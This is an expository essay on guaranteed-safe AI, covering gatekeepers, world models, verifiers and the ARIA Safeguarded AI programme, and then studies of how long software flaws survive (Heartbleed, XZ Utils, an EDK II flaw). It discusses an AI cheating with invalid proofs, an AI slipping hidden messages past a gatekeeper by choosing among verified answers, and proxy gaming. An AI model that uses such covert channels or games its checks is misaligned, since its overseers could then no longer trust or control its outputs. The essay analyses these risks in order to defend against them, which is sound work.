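Even without an adversary, a good test record is weaker evidence than it seems. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver having to step in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. That estimate is generous, because a car that failed once per million miles on average would still have a 37% chance of a clean record over that distance. The inference also assumes that the roads stay the same, but other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to driverless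 cars.

A proof can cover every case, and it is easy to check even if it was very hard to find. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a formal proof. People have to trust that code, but they don't have to trust the AI that found the proof or follow the proof themselves. If an AI tries to cheat by submitting an invalid proof, the checker rejects it. Tegmark and Omohundro add that no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. That is true only if the proof's assumptions hold, which they did not for binary search.

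### Specification, world model and verifier

A guaranteed safe AI system has three parts besides the AI. The safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. The world model describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. The verifier shows that the AI, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model, or it puts an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

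Some rules can be enforced without a world model. If an AI may only set a heater between 0 and 10 kilowatts, a program can enforce that limit by checking the number in each command. A rule that nobody may get burned concerns what happens after the command, so enforcing it requires a model of the heater and the people near it. The model can list everything those people might do instead of predicting what they will do, and the specification must then hold in every case.

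Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Part | Lower levels | Middle levels | Upper levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, or a learned simulator that nobody can read | Models of cause and effect, partly machine-made, which people test (2) or experts fully audit (3) | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physics (4), or a specification that holds in every possible world (5) |
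| Specification (0–7) | None, human judges' intuitions, or ordinary language that an AI interprets | Handwritten rules for limited properties (3), logic that uses neural networks to recognize human concepts (4), or AI-written rules whose parts people audit (5) | Handwritten rules for comprehensive safety (6), or everything people might want in every context (7) |
| Verifier (0–10) | None, tests, or fuzzing (up to 5) | Searches that would cover every input if they ran forever (6–7) | Searches that also show how much is still uncovered (8), a sound limit on the probability of failure (9), or such a limit with a proof that people can read (10) |

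They want a verifier at level 8 or above, which rules out nearly all current testing of AI systems. A high level on one scale does not make up for a low level on another. For example, a level 9 verifier combined with a learned simulator would prove facts only about the simulator, which might be as hard to understand as the AI.

### An example: a heater and its gatekeeper

Suppose an AI controls the heater in an industrial tank, and once a minute it proposes a power of p kilowatts, from 0 to 10. A small program called a gatekeeper passes the command on or blocks it. If it blocks the command, a simple backup controller turns the heater off. The engineers write down the following:

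- **Specification:** the temperature never exceeds 90°C.
- **World model:** the thermometer is accurate to within 0.5 degrees. In one minute the temperature rises by at most 0.5p + 1 degrees. Once the heater is off, the temperature rises by at most 2 more degrees before it falls.
- **Check:** the gatekeeper accepts a command only if the thermometer reading + 0.5 + (0.5p + 1) + 2 is no more than 90.

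At a reading of 82°C, the gatekeeper accepts any power up to 9 kilowatts. At 86°C it accepts at most 1 kilowatt, so it would block a request for 6 kilowatts.

The proof is short. After any accepted command, the true temperature is at most 88°C a minute later. If the gatekeeper blocks the next command, the heater turns off and the temperature rises by at most 2 degrees, to 90°C. The same reasoning applies to every later minute, so a tank that starts at 88°C or below never exceeds 90°C, whatever the AI proposes. The proof doesn't depend on how the AI works, so the AI can be a neural network of any size.

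Nora Ammann, who also worked on the 2024 paper, describes a similar design, the "black-box simplex architecture", in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The verifier has to show only that the backup controller could still recover from whatever the main controller does next, so looking a few steps ahead is enough.

The world model here is deliberately crude. It gives a limit that the temperature will not pass, rather than a prediction of the temperature. Ammann calls this a sound overapproximation, meaning that the model allows for everything the tank can really do and perhaps for some things it can't. The gatekeeper is therefore sound but not complete, and it will block some harmless commands.

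The world model may also be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this case. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof covers n steps, the system meets its specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the proof allows a failure probability of δ within the model, the total probability of failure is at most δ + 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

Suppose δ is zero and ε is one in a million per minute. The upper limit on the probability that the tank overheats is then 0.14% over a day (1,440 steps), 41% over a year, and more than 99% over ten years. The real risk could be far lower, but a limit above 99% gives no assurance, so the approach suits short periods after which somebody checks the system again.

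The value of ε has to come from evidence about the tank, since no proof can supply it. To support a value of one in a million by observation alone, with 95% confidence, the engineers would need about three million minutes without an error, or nearly six years. So they still have to rely on sampling, although the tank is much easier to sample than the AI because it won't behave differently when someone is testing it. The AI might still push the tank into unusual conditions that nobody measured.

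### Specifying harm

The heater's specification does not cover harm. Water at 60°C can burn a worker, and the AI could ruin a batch of medicine by keeping the tank too cold. To rule out harm in general, someone would have to define both harm and what it means to cause it. Dalrymple and colleagues cite attempts to do this but agree that neither is easy to formalize.

Proving that a chatbot won't give harmful advice would require a very detailed world model, because whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many facts about the person who receives it. A developer could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to find a neural network's beliefs. People also sometimes disagree about whether anyone was harmed.

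An easily measured substitute for what people want may stop working once an AI tries to satisfy it. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner might dump out its dirt so that it can clean it up again. If the specification is learned from human choices instead, even unlimited data may fit several different sets of preferences, and the result is usually another network that people can't read.

Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest starting with narrower requirements, such as that nobody can log in to a machine without the right credentials. They also want specifications that a system can satisfy completely. An AI required to keep a tank below 90°C gains nothing by cooling it further, whereas an AI told to make the tank as safe as possible would always be rewarded for more extreme measures.

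Ammann goes further in the published response, writing that the approach is best suited to fields with solid science and no chaotic behaviour, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and that it isn't promising for chatbots because language is too open. This narrows Tegmark and Omohundro's earlier claim that anyone who wants to be sure an AGI never lies should run only versions that provably don't.

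Even an AI that only answers technical questions could influence people through its choice of answers. If 1,000 designs all pass the verifier, the AI can send a hidden message of about ten bits by choosing among them. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. This limits hidden messages, but few practical problems have only one acceptable solution. A commenter asked what share of economically valuable work would qualify, and how anyone would write a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Another commenter suggested treating people as safe from any message below a certain number of bits, but admitted that nobody knows the number.

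### Dickson: the world has no complete rule book

Andrew Dickson, the critic Ammann quotes most, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules to reason from. Dickson considers society no easier to model. Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal tools to verify software for the landing, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20% of the risk to software.

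Omohundro replied that physicists do have a complete theory of everything that happens at everyday energies. Even if he is right, the theory doesn't help much in practice, because nobody can calculate what a human body will do from the equations for its particles. Engineers instead use simpler rules for particular materials and conditions, and these rules come partly from experiments.

Omohundro's better example was bridges. Engineers build them with confidence from design rules and tables of material strengths, and a computer could check a proof that a new design follows the rules. Another commenter objected that the rules work because the people who use them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to fall could look for a design that obeys every rule and collapses anyway. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice is unlikely to withstand powerful adversaries, and wants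 to replace it with proofs that cover every attack that a specified class of adversary could make. That would be a much larger project than formalizing the existing rules.

Dickson also argues that even a perfect theory needs data about the starting conditions. Mapping one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Ammann answers that a model needs this much detail only if it has to make exact predictions. The heater example supports her point, since the gatekeeper uses one thermometer reading and no data about individual molecules. The example shows that guarantees don't always require complete data, but not that useful limits exist for bodies or societies, where a limit loose enough to be true might lead the gatekeeper to block everything.

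The two sides are far apart, as their dispute over DNA shows. Tegmark and Omohundro imagined AI for biochemical design that would produce only what was "provably safe for humans". Dickson replied that predicting precisely how a new virus would affect someone would require simulating a whole body for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

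Proponents have given two answers. In the first, Ammann suggests checking whether any protein that a virus makes could help it enter a human cell. If none could, the virus can't infect people, and nobody has to simulate the rest of the body. Nobody can do this test yet, and it would also block some useful gene therapies. It addresses only infection by viruses, but DNA can do harm in other ways, such as when someone inserts it directly into a person's cells.

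Omohundro, in a comment on Ammann's response, gives up on having a machine decide which sequences are safe. Instead, a biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the DNA synthesis machine can't make anything else. This is much more feasible, because the specification is now a list. But human reviewers have to decide what goes on the list, which is the hardest part of the original problem.

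Dickson's complaint that proponents promise failure rates of zero applies better to the 2023 paper than to the 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues. Their definition allowed for a limit on the probability of failure, such as 1%, as well as for absolute proofs. Ammann is right that there is a middle ground between certainty and a rough estimate. But a 1% limit is a much weaker promise than the name "guaranteed safe" suggests, and a 1% chance of catastrophe would be far too high.

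Finally, Dickson asks how anyone would know that the machine in front of them matches the one described in the proof, with no hidden changes or manufacturing defects. Ammann proposes cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system, but acknowledges that these depend on hardware nobody has tampered with. Users of an online AI service would have to trust hardware they never see.

### Hatfield-Dodds: the difficulty has only moved

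Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a property-based testing tool that about a million developers use, and attended the workshop where researchers drafted the 2024 paper. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that formal verification deserves a place among safety methods but that many papers claim too much for it.

One of the talk's arguments is that even a small language model has far too many weights for verification tools to handle. Ammann largely agrees, but replies that the proposal is to prove statements about a formal model of the world, not about a large network's weights. Omohundro makes the same point about gatekeepers. This reply rebuts the objection, because the proof about the heater would be the same for any AI.

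The objection that proof moves the difficulty to the world model is harder to answer. A proponent who has verified the heater still has to convince Hatfield-Dodds that the world model matches the real tank. Hatfield-Dodds would rather skip the formal model and do threat modelling directly, which means listing what could go wrong and explaining why each item would or wouldn't be a problem.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated part of this. They argue that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a strong reply for the heater, because its assumptions fit in three sentences, which any engineer can dispute far more easily than billions of weights. The reply is weak if the world model has to cover an economy, since the assumptions might then fill thousands of pages or sit inside another neural network.

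Threat modelling and proof also catch different mistakes. Someone listing threats to the tank would probably ask whether the thermometer could stick or a worker could fill the tank with another liquid. Nothing in the proof prompts those questions, but the proof covers every possible sequence of commands, including ones that nobody listing threats would think of. An engineer with enough time would do both, probably starting with the list because the world model depends on it.

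Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI would need to predict the world well to carry out a complicated plan to take power, so if AI becomes that dangerous, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But the AI's knowledge might not be in a form that people can audit. A safety guarantee also has to rule out every plan that could work, whereas an attacker needs to find only one.

Omohundro answered the talk by reversing the burden of proof, arguing that a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe and that powerful AI systems will probably find and exploit every weakness. This is a reason to want proofs, but it doesn't make them easier to get.

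Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that people would stick to AI "tools" that only solve problems. Anyone could turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action to take next and carrying out the answer. Omohundro thinks AI systems that accept formal specifications and return solutions with proofs could solve any problem people want solved, and wants to protect infrastructure against agents that operate outside this arrangement. Omohundro also worries that models small enough to run on a phone may soon be able to do harm, and a gatekeeper offers no protection against an AI that somebody runs without one.

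Replying to Ammann, Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates use well-understood, closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but the dangers of near-future AI in general to argue that it is important. Hatfield-Dodds also found it odd to call the result a guarantee while planning for monitoring in case the model is wrong, and said the proposal was "vaporware" until someone demonstrated it. Another commenter thought this unfair because the paper was recent and several funded projects had only just begun.

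### What ARIA has built and changed

The largest of these efforts is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that David Dalrymple designed for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original plan, from early 2024, was to show that powerful AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that such AI should operate only through gatekeepers. The programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027.

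In 2025, ARIA cancelled its plan to spend £18 million on a new organization that would train specialized AI for the programme, and moved the money to open-source tools for writing models and checking proofs. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. This supports the proponents' expectation that AI would soon make proofs much easier to produce. Dickson had already accepted that AI could help with proofs, and doubted only that it would help enough with models and specifications.

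ARIA also dropped a planned further round of funding for physical applications, in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials, in favour of cybersecurity. One reason, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, was that AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's new thesis of May 2026, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Ammann, who now directs the programme, wants it to make society more resilient instead. The emphasis has moved from containing powerful AI to protecting the systems it might attack.

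ARIA gave speed and urgency as its reasons for this decision, and it did not report that the physical projects had failed. The decision therefore does not clearly support Dickson's argument, even though software is the area where the rules are most complete. ARIA allowed the physical projects already under way to finish. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes they described, and is working with companies to test applications.

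Much of the other work so far is theoretical. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams assigned to define languages for world models, specifications and proof certificates. By September 2026, some had finished and others were still working. The tools are meant to let many AI agents write and check formal proofs at the same time.

By October 2026, ARIA was also funding eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims include containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA is looking for three to six more teams, at about £2.5–3.5 million each, to build security software with machine-checked proofs. The teams will work in eight-week sprints, and ARIA will have a separate group attack each verified system. These attacks can test whether the proofs' assumptions hold against an adversary, which is close to the demonstration that Hatfield-Dodds asked for, at least for software.

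In the new thesis, Ammann also accepts much of the argument that the difficulty moves elsewhere. He writes that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people must understand and audit carefully. The programme is therefore developing tools that show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. AI systems will also help write the specifications. Ammann's open questions include how far people can rely on those systems, and Dickson's problem of how to show an outsider that a proof belongs to the system it came with.

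## How long serious flaws survive in widely used software

The argument that software's record counts against verifying AI starts from the premise that serious flaws survive for years in open code that experts have read. Researchers have measured how long thousands of vulnerabilities survived by dating the changes that introduced and removed each one. Individual cases are better evidence of whether experts had read the faulty code.

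### Dating a flaw

Open-source projects record every change to their code, usually with a tool called Git. A vulnerability's lifetime runs from the change that introduced it to the change that fixed it. Researchers can find the fix fairly easily, because developers often name the flaw they are fixing or give its number in the CVE list, a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Finding the change that introduced the flaw is much harder, since nobody noticed the mistake at the time. Researchers can trace some flaws by hand, but for thousands of them they use Git as a shortcut, looking up which earlier change last touched each line that the fix altered.

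Estimates of how long a flaw survived depend on how researchers date its origin. Suppose a fix in 2018 alters four lines, three of which last changed in 2010 and one in 2016. Li and Paxson (2017), who studied more than 3,000 vulnerabilities in 682 projects for *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, used the most recent date, so they would date this flaw to 2016 and give it a lifetime of two years. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, average the dates, weighting each by the number of lines last changed then. They would date the flaw to mid-2011 and give it a lifetime of six and a half years.

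Li and Paxson chose a rule that gives a lower bound on a flaw's lifetime, but the bound can be far too low. The most recent change to a line may have nothing to do with the flaw, for example if someone only renamed a variable. In their data, 6.5% of the vulnerabilities seemed to have lasted less than ten days. When they looked into these, they found older flaws in recently edited code.

Alexopoulos and colleagues tested both rules on 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origins people had already traced by hand. The true mean lifetime was 1,248 days. Li and Paxson's rule underestimated it by 347 days, and the averaging rule overestimated it by 117 days. The averaging rule is still unreliable for a single flaw, because its errors have a standard deviation of more than 900 days. These errors mostly cancel out in large groups, and the margin of error for a group of 100 flaws is about 176 days either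 way.

The headline results differ by much more than 347 days. Li and Paxson report that half of their projects had a median lifetime above 438 days, while Alexopoulos and colleagues report a mean of 1,501 days. These are different statistics about different software. A few very old flaws can raise a mean a lot without affecting the median, and most of Li and Paxson's projects contributed only one vulnerability. A fairer comparison is the share of vulnerabilities that lasted more than three years, which was about a third in Li and Paxson's data and almost half in the later study.

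### Eleven projects

Alexopoulos and colleagues collected 5,914 vulnerabilities from 11 widely used projects written mainly in C or C++. The mean lifetime was about four years, but it varied a lot between projects:

| Project | Mean lifetime (years) | Median lifetime (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium (web browser) | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| FFmpeg (video and audio) | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Firefox (web browser) | 3.7 | 3.0 |
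| Linux kernel (core of the operating system) | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| PHP (programming language for websites) | 7.9 | 7.3 |
| Tcpdump (network monitoring) | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| All vulnerabilities | 4.1 | 3.0 |

The most dangerous flaws do not seem to be found any sooner than others. Li and Paxson found almost no correlation between a vulnerability's severity and its lifetime, but some types lasted longer than others. The median was 230 days for a common flaw in websites' database queries and 781 days for buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory. Alexopoulos and colleagues saw a similar pattern across all their data, but within Linux, Chromium or Firefox the differences between types were not statistically significant. They think the overall pattern exists because some projects have both longer-lived flaws and more flaws of certain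 types.

The mean lifetime also rose by about 43 days for each later year of fixes. Alexopoulos and colleagues think developers were probably adding vulnerabilities at least as fast as they were fixing them. If developers had instead been introducing fewer new flaws and working through a backlog of old ones, the distribution of lifetimes should have changed shape, with fewer young flaws in it, but it kept the same shape and only stretched. However, vulnerabilities were younger on average than the code around them, and in Chromium this gap was growing, which may mean that the oldest parts of a program do eventually become safer.

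Fuzzing came into wide use in open-source projects around 2016. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected it to raise the mean lifetime of vulnerabilities at first, as fuzzers found old flaws, and then to lower it as they caught new flaws quickly. To check, they compared memory faults in Linux, the natural targets of fuzzing, with other Linux vulnerabilities. Lifetimes in the two groups followed the same trend through 2020, with no sign of either effect.

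Fuzzing can prevent many vulnerabilities without shortening the lifetimes of those that reach the CVE list. One fuzzer found more than 3,000 Linux bugs that developers then fixed, but most of them never got a CVE number, sometimes because the fix came before the next release. Fuzzers also keep improving. A researcher who fuzzed Linux's code for USB devices reported a batch of vulnerabilities in 2017 and another in 2019. Two of the five longest-lived flaws traced by hand were in USB code, and the same fuzzer found both after about 13 years.

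### What a four-year mean implies

The lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, in which the share of flaws that last longer than t years is e^(−t/m), where m is the mean. The table works this out for means close to those of Chromium, the whole collection and OpenSSL:

| Mean lifetime | Fixed within a year | Half fixed after | Still there after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 39% | 1.4 years | 0.7% |
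| 4 years | 22% | 2.8 years | 8% |
| 7 years | 13% | 4.9 years | 24% |

Alexopoulos and colleagues found that an exponential curve fits the lifetimes of flaws well up to about 5,000 days, or nearly 14 years, which covers 98% of their data. It fits single projects less well. The median lifetime of flaws in OpenSSL was 6.9 years, for example, but an exponential distribution with the same mean would have a median of 4.9.

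Under an exponential distribution with a mean of four years, a flaw that has survived ten years of use and review has a 22% chance of removal in the next year, the same as a flaw that is one year old. Its age is therefore no reason to expect somebody to find it soon. Alexopoulos and colleagues conclude that the vulnerabilities in a given project are about equally hard to find and are discovered in random order. That conclusion covers only flaws that somebody has found, and a project may also contain others that are much harder to find.

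These rates also suggest that an AI model could be replaced before most of its flaws are found, since developers often replace their leading models within about a year. At the rate in the four-year row, people would find 22% of a model's flaws in that time. The real rate could be much faster or slower, but a new model has not had the years of use that exposed many of the flaws in old software.

### Ordinary bugs in the Linux kernel

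A larger and more recent collection of bugs shows shorter lifetimes. When Linux developers fix a bug, they often add a tag that names the change that caused it. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, gathered every such tag since April 2005 and found 125,183 pairs of a bug and its fix. The mean lifetime was 2.1 years and the median was 0.7 years. About 13.5% of the bugs lasted more than five years, and 4.2% lasted more than ten.

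Most of these are ordinary bugs, typically crashes or memory leaks that nobody would use in an attack. Only 158 of the records include a CVE number. That undercounts the vulnerabilities, because the kernel's developers have assigned thousands of CVE numbers since they took over assigning them in February 2024. Linux vulnerabilities in the older study lasted more than twice as long on average as these bugs. One likely reason is that developers catch many ordinary bugs soon after making them, before anyone would list them as vulnerabilities.

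The longest-lived bug in Qu's collection lasted 20.7 years. That is almost exactly the time between the start of Linux's Git history and the day Qu collected the data, so the bug may well predate that history.

Another bug lasted 19 years. A developer introduced it in August 2006 while fixing a different problem. The fix removed a line that lowered the count of how many parts of the kernel were using an object. The kernel frees an object's memory when this count reaches zero. After the change, the count in rare cases went up twice and down once, so the kernel never freed the object. Reproducing the bug required running one particular test in a loop for about 20 minutes, and Qu writes that nobody did this for two decades.

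Bugs in the kernel's graphics code lasted 1.4 years on average, compared with 4.2 years in its drivers for CAN bus, a network used mainly in vehicles. Qu thinks bugs in the graphics code are found sooner because it has its own fuzzing setup, while few people test niche protocols like CAN bus. The comparison alone can't show this, since graphics code may also change faster and have more users. But it fits the idea that fuzzing catches many bugs too early for them to appear in studies of vulnerabilities.

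Recent studies don't all measure a flaw's lifetime the same way. In *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades*, Przymus, Weiner and colleagues (2026) examined 6,464 Linux vulnerabilities and found a median lifetime of 1,976 days, or 5.4 years. Linux developers maintain several older versions of the kernel for users who don't want frequent changes. Przymus and colleagues count a vulnerability once for each version it affects and measure its lifetime until a fix reaches that version. The median was about three years for the newest version and more than seven for the oldest. This method comes closer to measuring what users of older versions experience, but its results aren't comparable with lifetimes measured only to the first fix.

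### What the averages leave out

All these studies start from fixes, so they measure lifetimes only for flaws that somebody found and fixed. Leaving out undiscovered flaws, however old, makes the record look better than it is. If half of all vulnerabilities stayed hidden forever, the mean lifetime of the rest could still be four years.

The distortion is severe for recent code. Suppose vulnerabilities last four years on average, and somebody studies those that entered a program exactly two years ago. People would have fixed 39% of them so far, and those would have a mean lifetime of only 11 months. Vulnerabilities would seem to last less than a quarter as long as they do, because none that last more than two years could have been fixed yet.

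Qu found that Linux bugs introduced in 2010 lasted 9.9 years on average, and those from 2022 only 0.8 years. This comparison is misleading, because no bug from 2022 could have lasted even five years by the time of the study. Qu therefore prefers to compare the share of bugs that developers found within a year, which rose from 0% for 2010 to 69% for 2022, and calls this real progress. Some of it probably is, but the 0% is hard to believe, since kernel developers surely fixed some of their 2010 mistakes within a year. More likely, few of them tagged their fixes at the time, in which case part of the improvement is only better record-keeping. Even now, only about 28% of the changes that mention a fix have the tag.

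Other biases can make flaws seem to last longer than they do. A developer may delete or rewrite faulty code without noticing the flaw, which is then never counted, even though it may have been short-lived. A vulnerability caught before release usually gets no CVE number either. The recorded end date can also be too early, because some fixes don't fully work. Li and Paxson found that about 7% of security fixes were incomplete.

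### Old flaws and AI discovery

The data of Qu and of Przymus and colleagues end before most of the AI discoveries of 2026. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) covers that year in a decade of public records, including more than 300,000 entries from the CVE list. They found that the number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026 and that a growing share was rated high or critical. Reports of severe flaws that had survived at least ten years in widely used code became several times more frequent. The time from a report to its fix did not noticeably change.

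This rise would come from removing old flaws, but it could easily be mistaken for a decline in software quality. Suppose developers normally fix 1,000 vulnerabilities a year, with a mean lifetime of four years. If AI reviewers find another 250 that are 14 years old on average, the mean rises to six years, even though the software contains 250 fewer flaws than it otherwise would. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected fuzzing to cause the same temporary increase. The mean will fall again only if the old flaws run out.

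It is unclear whether undiscovered flaws in widely used software will run out. Lbath and colleagues cite one study that found no clear sign of this in mature software and another that found a decline in discoveries in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, after years of audits. But a decline in discoveries doesn't prove that few flaws remain. The AI company Anthropic reports that many of the flaws its model Claude Mythos Preview found were ten or twenty years old, and that the oldest had been in OpenBSD for 27 years.

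Old flaws also turn up in code that people reviewed. Maintainers must approve every change to the Linux kernel, so at least one person other than the author should have looked at each one. Przymus and colleagues asked an operating systems engineer and a security engineer to examine 23 large changes that had introduced vulnerabilities. Most were complex, well-engineered contributions that had been reviewed. One added an entire file system, with more than 24,000 lines in 55 files. By contrast, three quarters of fixes add nine lines or fewer. A reviewer of the original change had to notice a few bad lines among hundreds or thousands, with no hint that anything was wrong.

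### Heartbleed

Heartbleed was a vulnerability in OpenSSL, the library that a large part of the web uses to encrypt connections. A computer could ask a server to send back a short message, and had to state its length. OpenSSL didn't check that the stated length matched the message. An attacker could send a single letter and claim it was about 64,000 letters long, and the server would return the letter followed by whatever was next to it in memory, which could include passwords or the server's secret keys.

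The faulty code entered OpenSSL at the end of 2011 and reached users in March 2012. In 2014 a researcher at Google and a team at the Finnish company Codenomicon each found the flaw, and it became public that April. Much of the web depended on OpenSSL, but only one developer worked on it full-time, and the project received about $2,000 a year in donations. Several large technology companies began to pay for its upkeep soon afterwards.

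A second developer reviewed the OpenSSL change that introduced the Heartbleed flaw before accepting it but, like the change's author, missed the absent check. Very few people were looking at the code, but the case doesn't prove that nobody was, as people often claim. With more money, OpenSSL could have had more reviewers and better tests, and one of them might have caught the flaw, though we can't tell from this case how likely that was.

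Heartbleed survived in OpenSSL for a little over two years, less than a third of the mean lifetime of vulnerabilities in that software. It did so much damage because many servers used the code and the attack was easy. A shorter average lifetime would be good, but it would not rule out another flaw like Heartbleed.

### XZ Utils

The studies above mostly concern accidental flaws, but the backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux, was deliberate. A single volunteer had maintained the project for years. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful changes in 2021, gradually won the volunteer's trust and became a maintainer too. In early 2024 this person published two releases with hidden code that could have let its creator take control of many computers through a common remote login program.

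An ordinary reading of the source code would probably not have revealed the backdoor. The attacker had disguised important parts of it as data files, which reviewers rarely read, and some of it was only in the packaged releases, not in the public record of changes. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found it in late March because logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than usual. By then it had been in a release for about five weeks and had reached mainly test versions of Linux.

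Thin staffing gave the attacker an opening, since a tired volunteer had good reason to welcome help. But more reviewers might still have missed the backdoor, because the attacker knew what reviewers usually look at and put it elsewhere. The backdoor's short lifetime is not very reassuring either, because Freund found it while investigating slow logins, not while checking XZ Utils. A backdoor without that side effect could have lasted much longer. Studies of flaw lifetimes also leave out any backdoors that nobody has noticed.

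### The EDK II flaw

A flaw in EDK II lasted far longer. EDK II is open-source code that most hardware makers use to build firmware, the software that runs first when a computer is switched on. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) traces the flaw, a miscalculation of a message's length, to April 2008. TianoCore, which maintains EDK II, disclosed the flaw on 22 October 2026 and rated its severity 9.5 out of 10.

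The flaw is in the part of EDK II that lets a machine load its operating system over a network, as companies often do when they set up many servers at once. An attacker who can reach the machine during this short loading period can crash it without a password, and one who also knows its firmware version can run code on it before the operating system loads. In a laboratory test, Google's researchers got around Secure Boot, which is meant to stop a computer from starting unapproved software.

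A lifetime of 18 and a half years is long even by the standards of these studies. If lifetimes follow an exponential distribution, about 1% of flaws last that long when the mean is four years, and about 7% when the mean is seven. These figures are rough because the curve no longer fits well at such ages.

According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware*, Anthropic reports that maintainers had revised the flawed code four times, security auditors had reviewed it and fuzzing projects had targeted it. In November 2010 the same bad calculation also spread to new code for IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses. The security company Quarkslab later found nine other vulnerabilities in the package's IPv6 code, made public in January 2024, but this flaw remained. None of this proves that anybody studied the faulty lines closely, since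 an auditor can skim and a fuzzer can miss part of a program.

The Hacker News reports that the package had also lacked a designated maintainer since mid-2023, and that in February 2026 TianoCore ranked it first among the unmaintained packages that needed attention. But the flaw was already 15 years old when the package lost its maintainer, so neglect can explain only about the last three years. For most of the flaw's lifetime, the better explanation is that people examined the code and missed it, or examined something nearby.

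Google's firmware security team found the flaw in May 2026 with a system built on the company's Gemini models. Before passing a report to an engineer, the system cross-checks possible flaws, removes duplicates and tests whether an attacker could reach the faulty code. An unreleased Anthropic model found the same flaw in early September, before the public disclosure. It worked from the code alone, without crash reports or testing tools to show it where to look. A careful enough human reader could therefore have found the flaw by reading the code. The overflow in binary search was harder to see because it depended on facts outside the code.

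Two companies found the flaw within about four months of each other. Developers usually keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready, assuming that nobody else is likely to find it in the meantime. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that others rediscover only about 5.7% of secretly held vulnerabilities each year. One coincidence isn't enough to show that this rate has risen, but if many people run similar AI models on the same code, they should find the same flaws more often, and some of those people will be attackers.

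A fix for EDK II now exists, but each hardware maker has to build it into new firmware for each of its models, and the owners then have to install it. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that this could take months. Studies of how long flaws survive miss this delay if they stop counting at the first fix in a project's own code.

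## Why reviewers miss flaws

Several experiments have tested how many known flaws people find when they review code. They show that people miss well-known kinds of flaw in code they were asked to read, and they suggest some reasons why. The experiments use short pieces of code and people from outside the project, so they can't measure how well a project's own reviewers do.

### Thirty reviewers and seven vulnerabilities

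In one study from *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of California, Berkeley, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small content management system (a program for running a website). The system had seven known vulnerabilities, all of common types, and none of the developers found all seven.

That result alone doesn't show that the reviewers were bad. If a reviewer has a 60% chance of finding each flaw, independently of the others, the chance of finding all seven is 0.6⁷, or about 3%. The chance that none of 30 such reviewers finds all seven is then 43%. But the dissertation also reports that the reviewers' effectiveness was low overall and varied a lot from person to person.

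Neither experience nor education explained the variation, although with only 30 people the study could have missed a moderate effect. Reviewers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. Some may have been more willing to report anything suspicious, in which case a project that chose the reviewers who reported the most would also get more false alarms.

### A familiar flaw and an unfamiliar one

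*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) tested whether developers notice when a program uses input without checking it. The 146 participants, most of whom had at least three years of professional experience, reviewed about 140 lines of Java code for managing employees' vacations. They knew the study was about code review, but not that it was about security.

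Each participant saw one of two versions. In the first, the program built a database command by pasting in an employee number supplied by a user. An attacker could type part of a command instead of a number and make the database return other people's records. This attack, called SQL injection, is a standard textbook example. In the second version, the program let employees buy extra vacation days but didn't check that the number of days was positive. Someone who bought minus five days would receive money instead of paying it.

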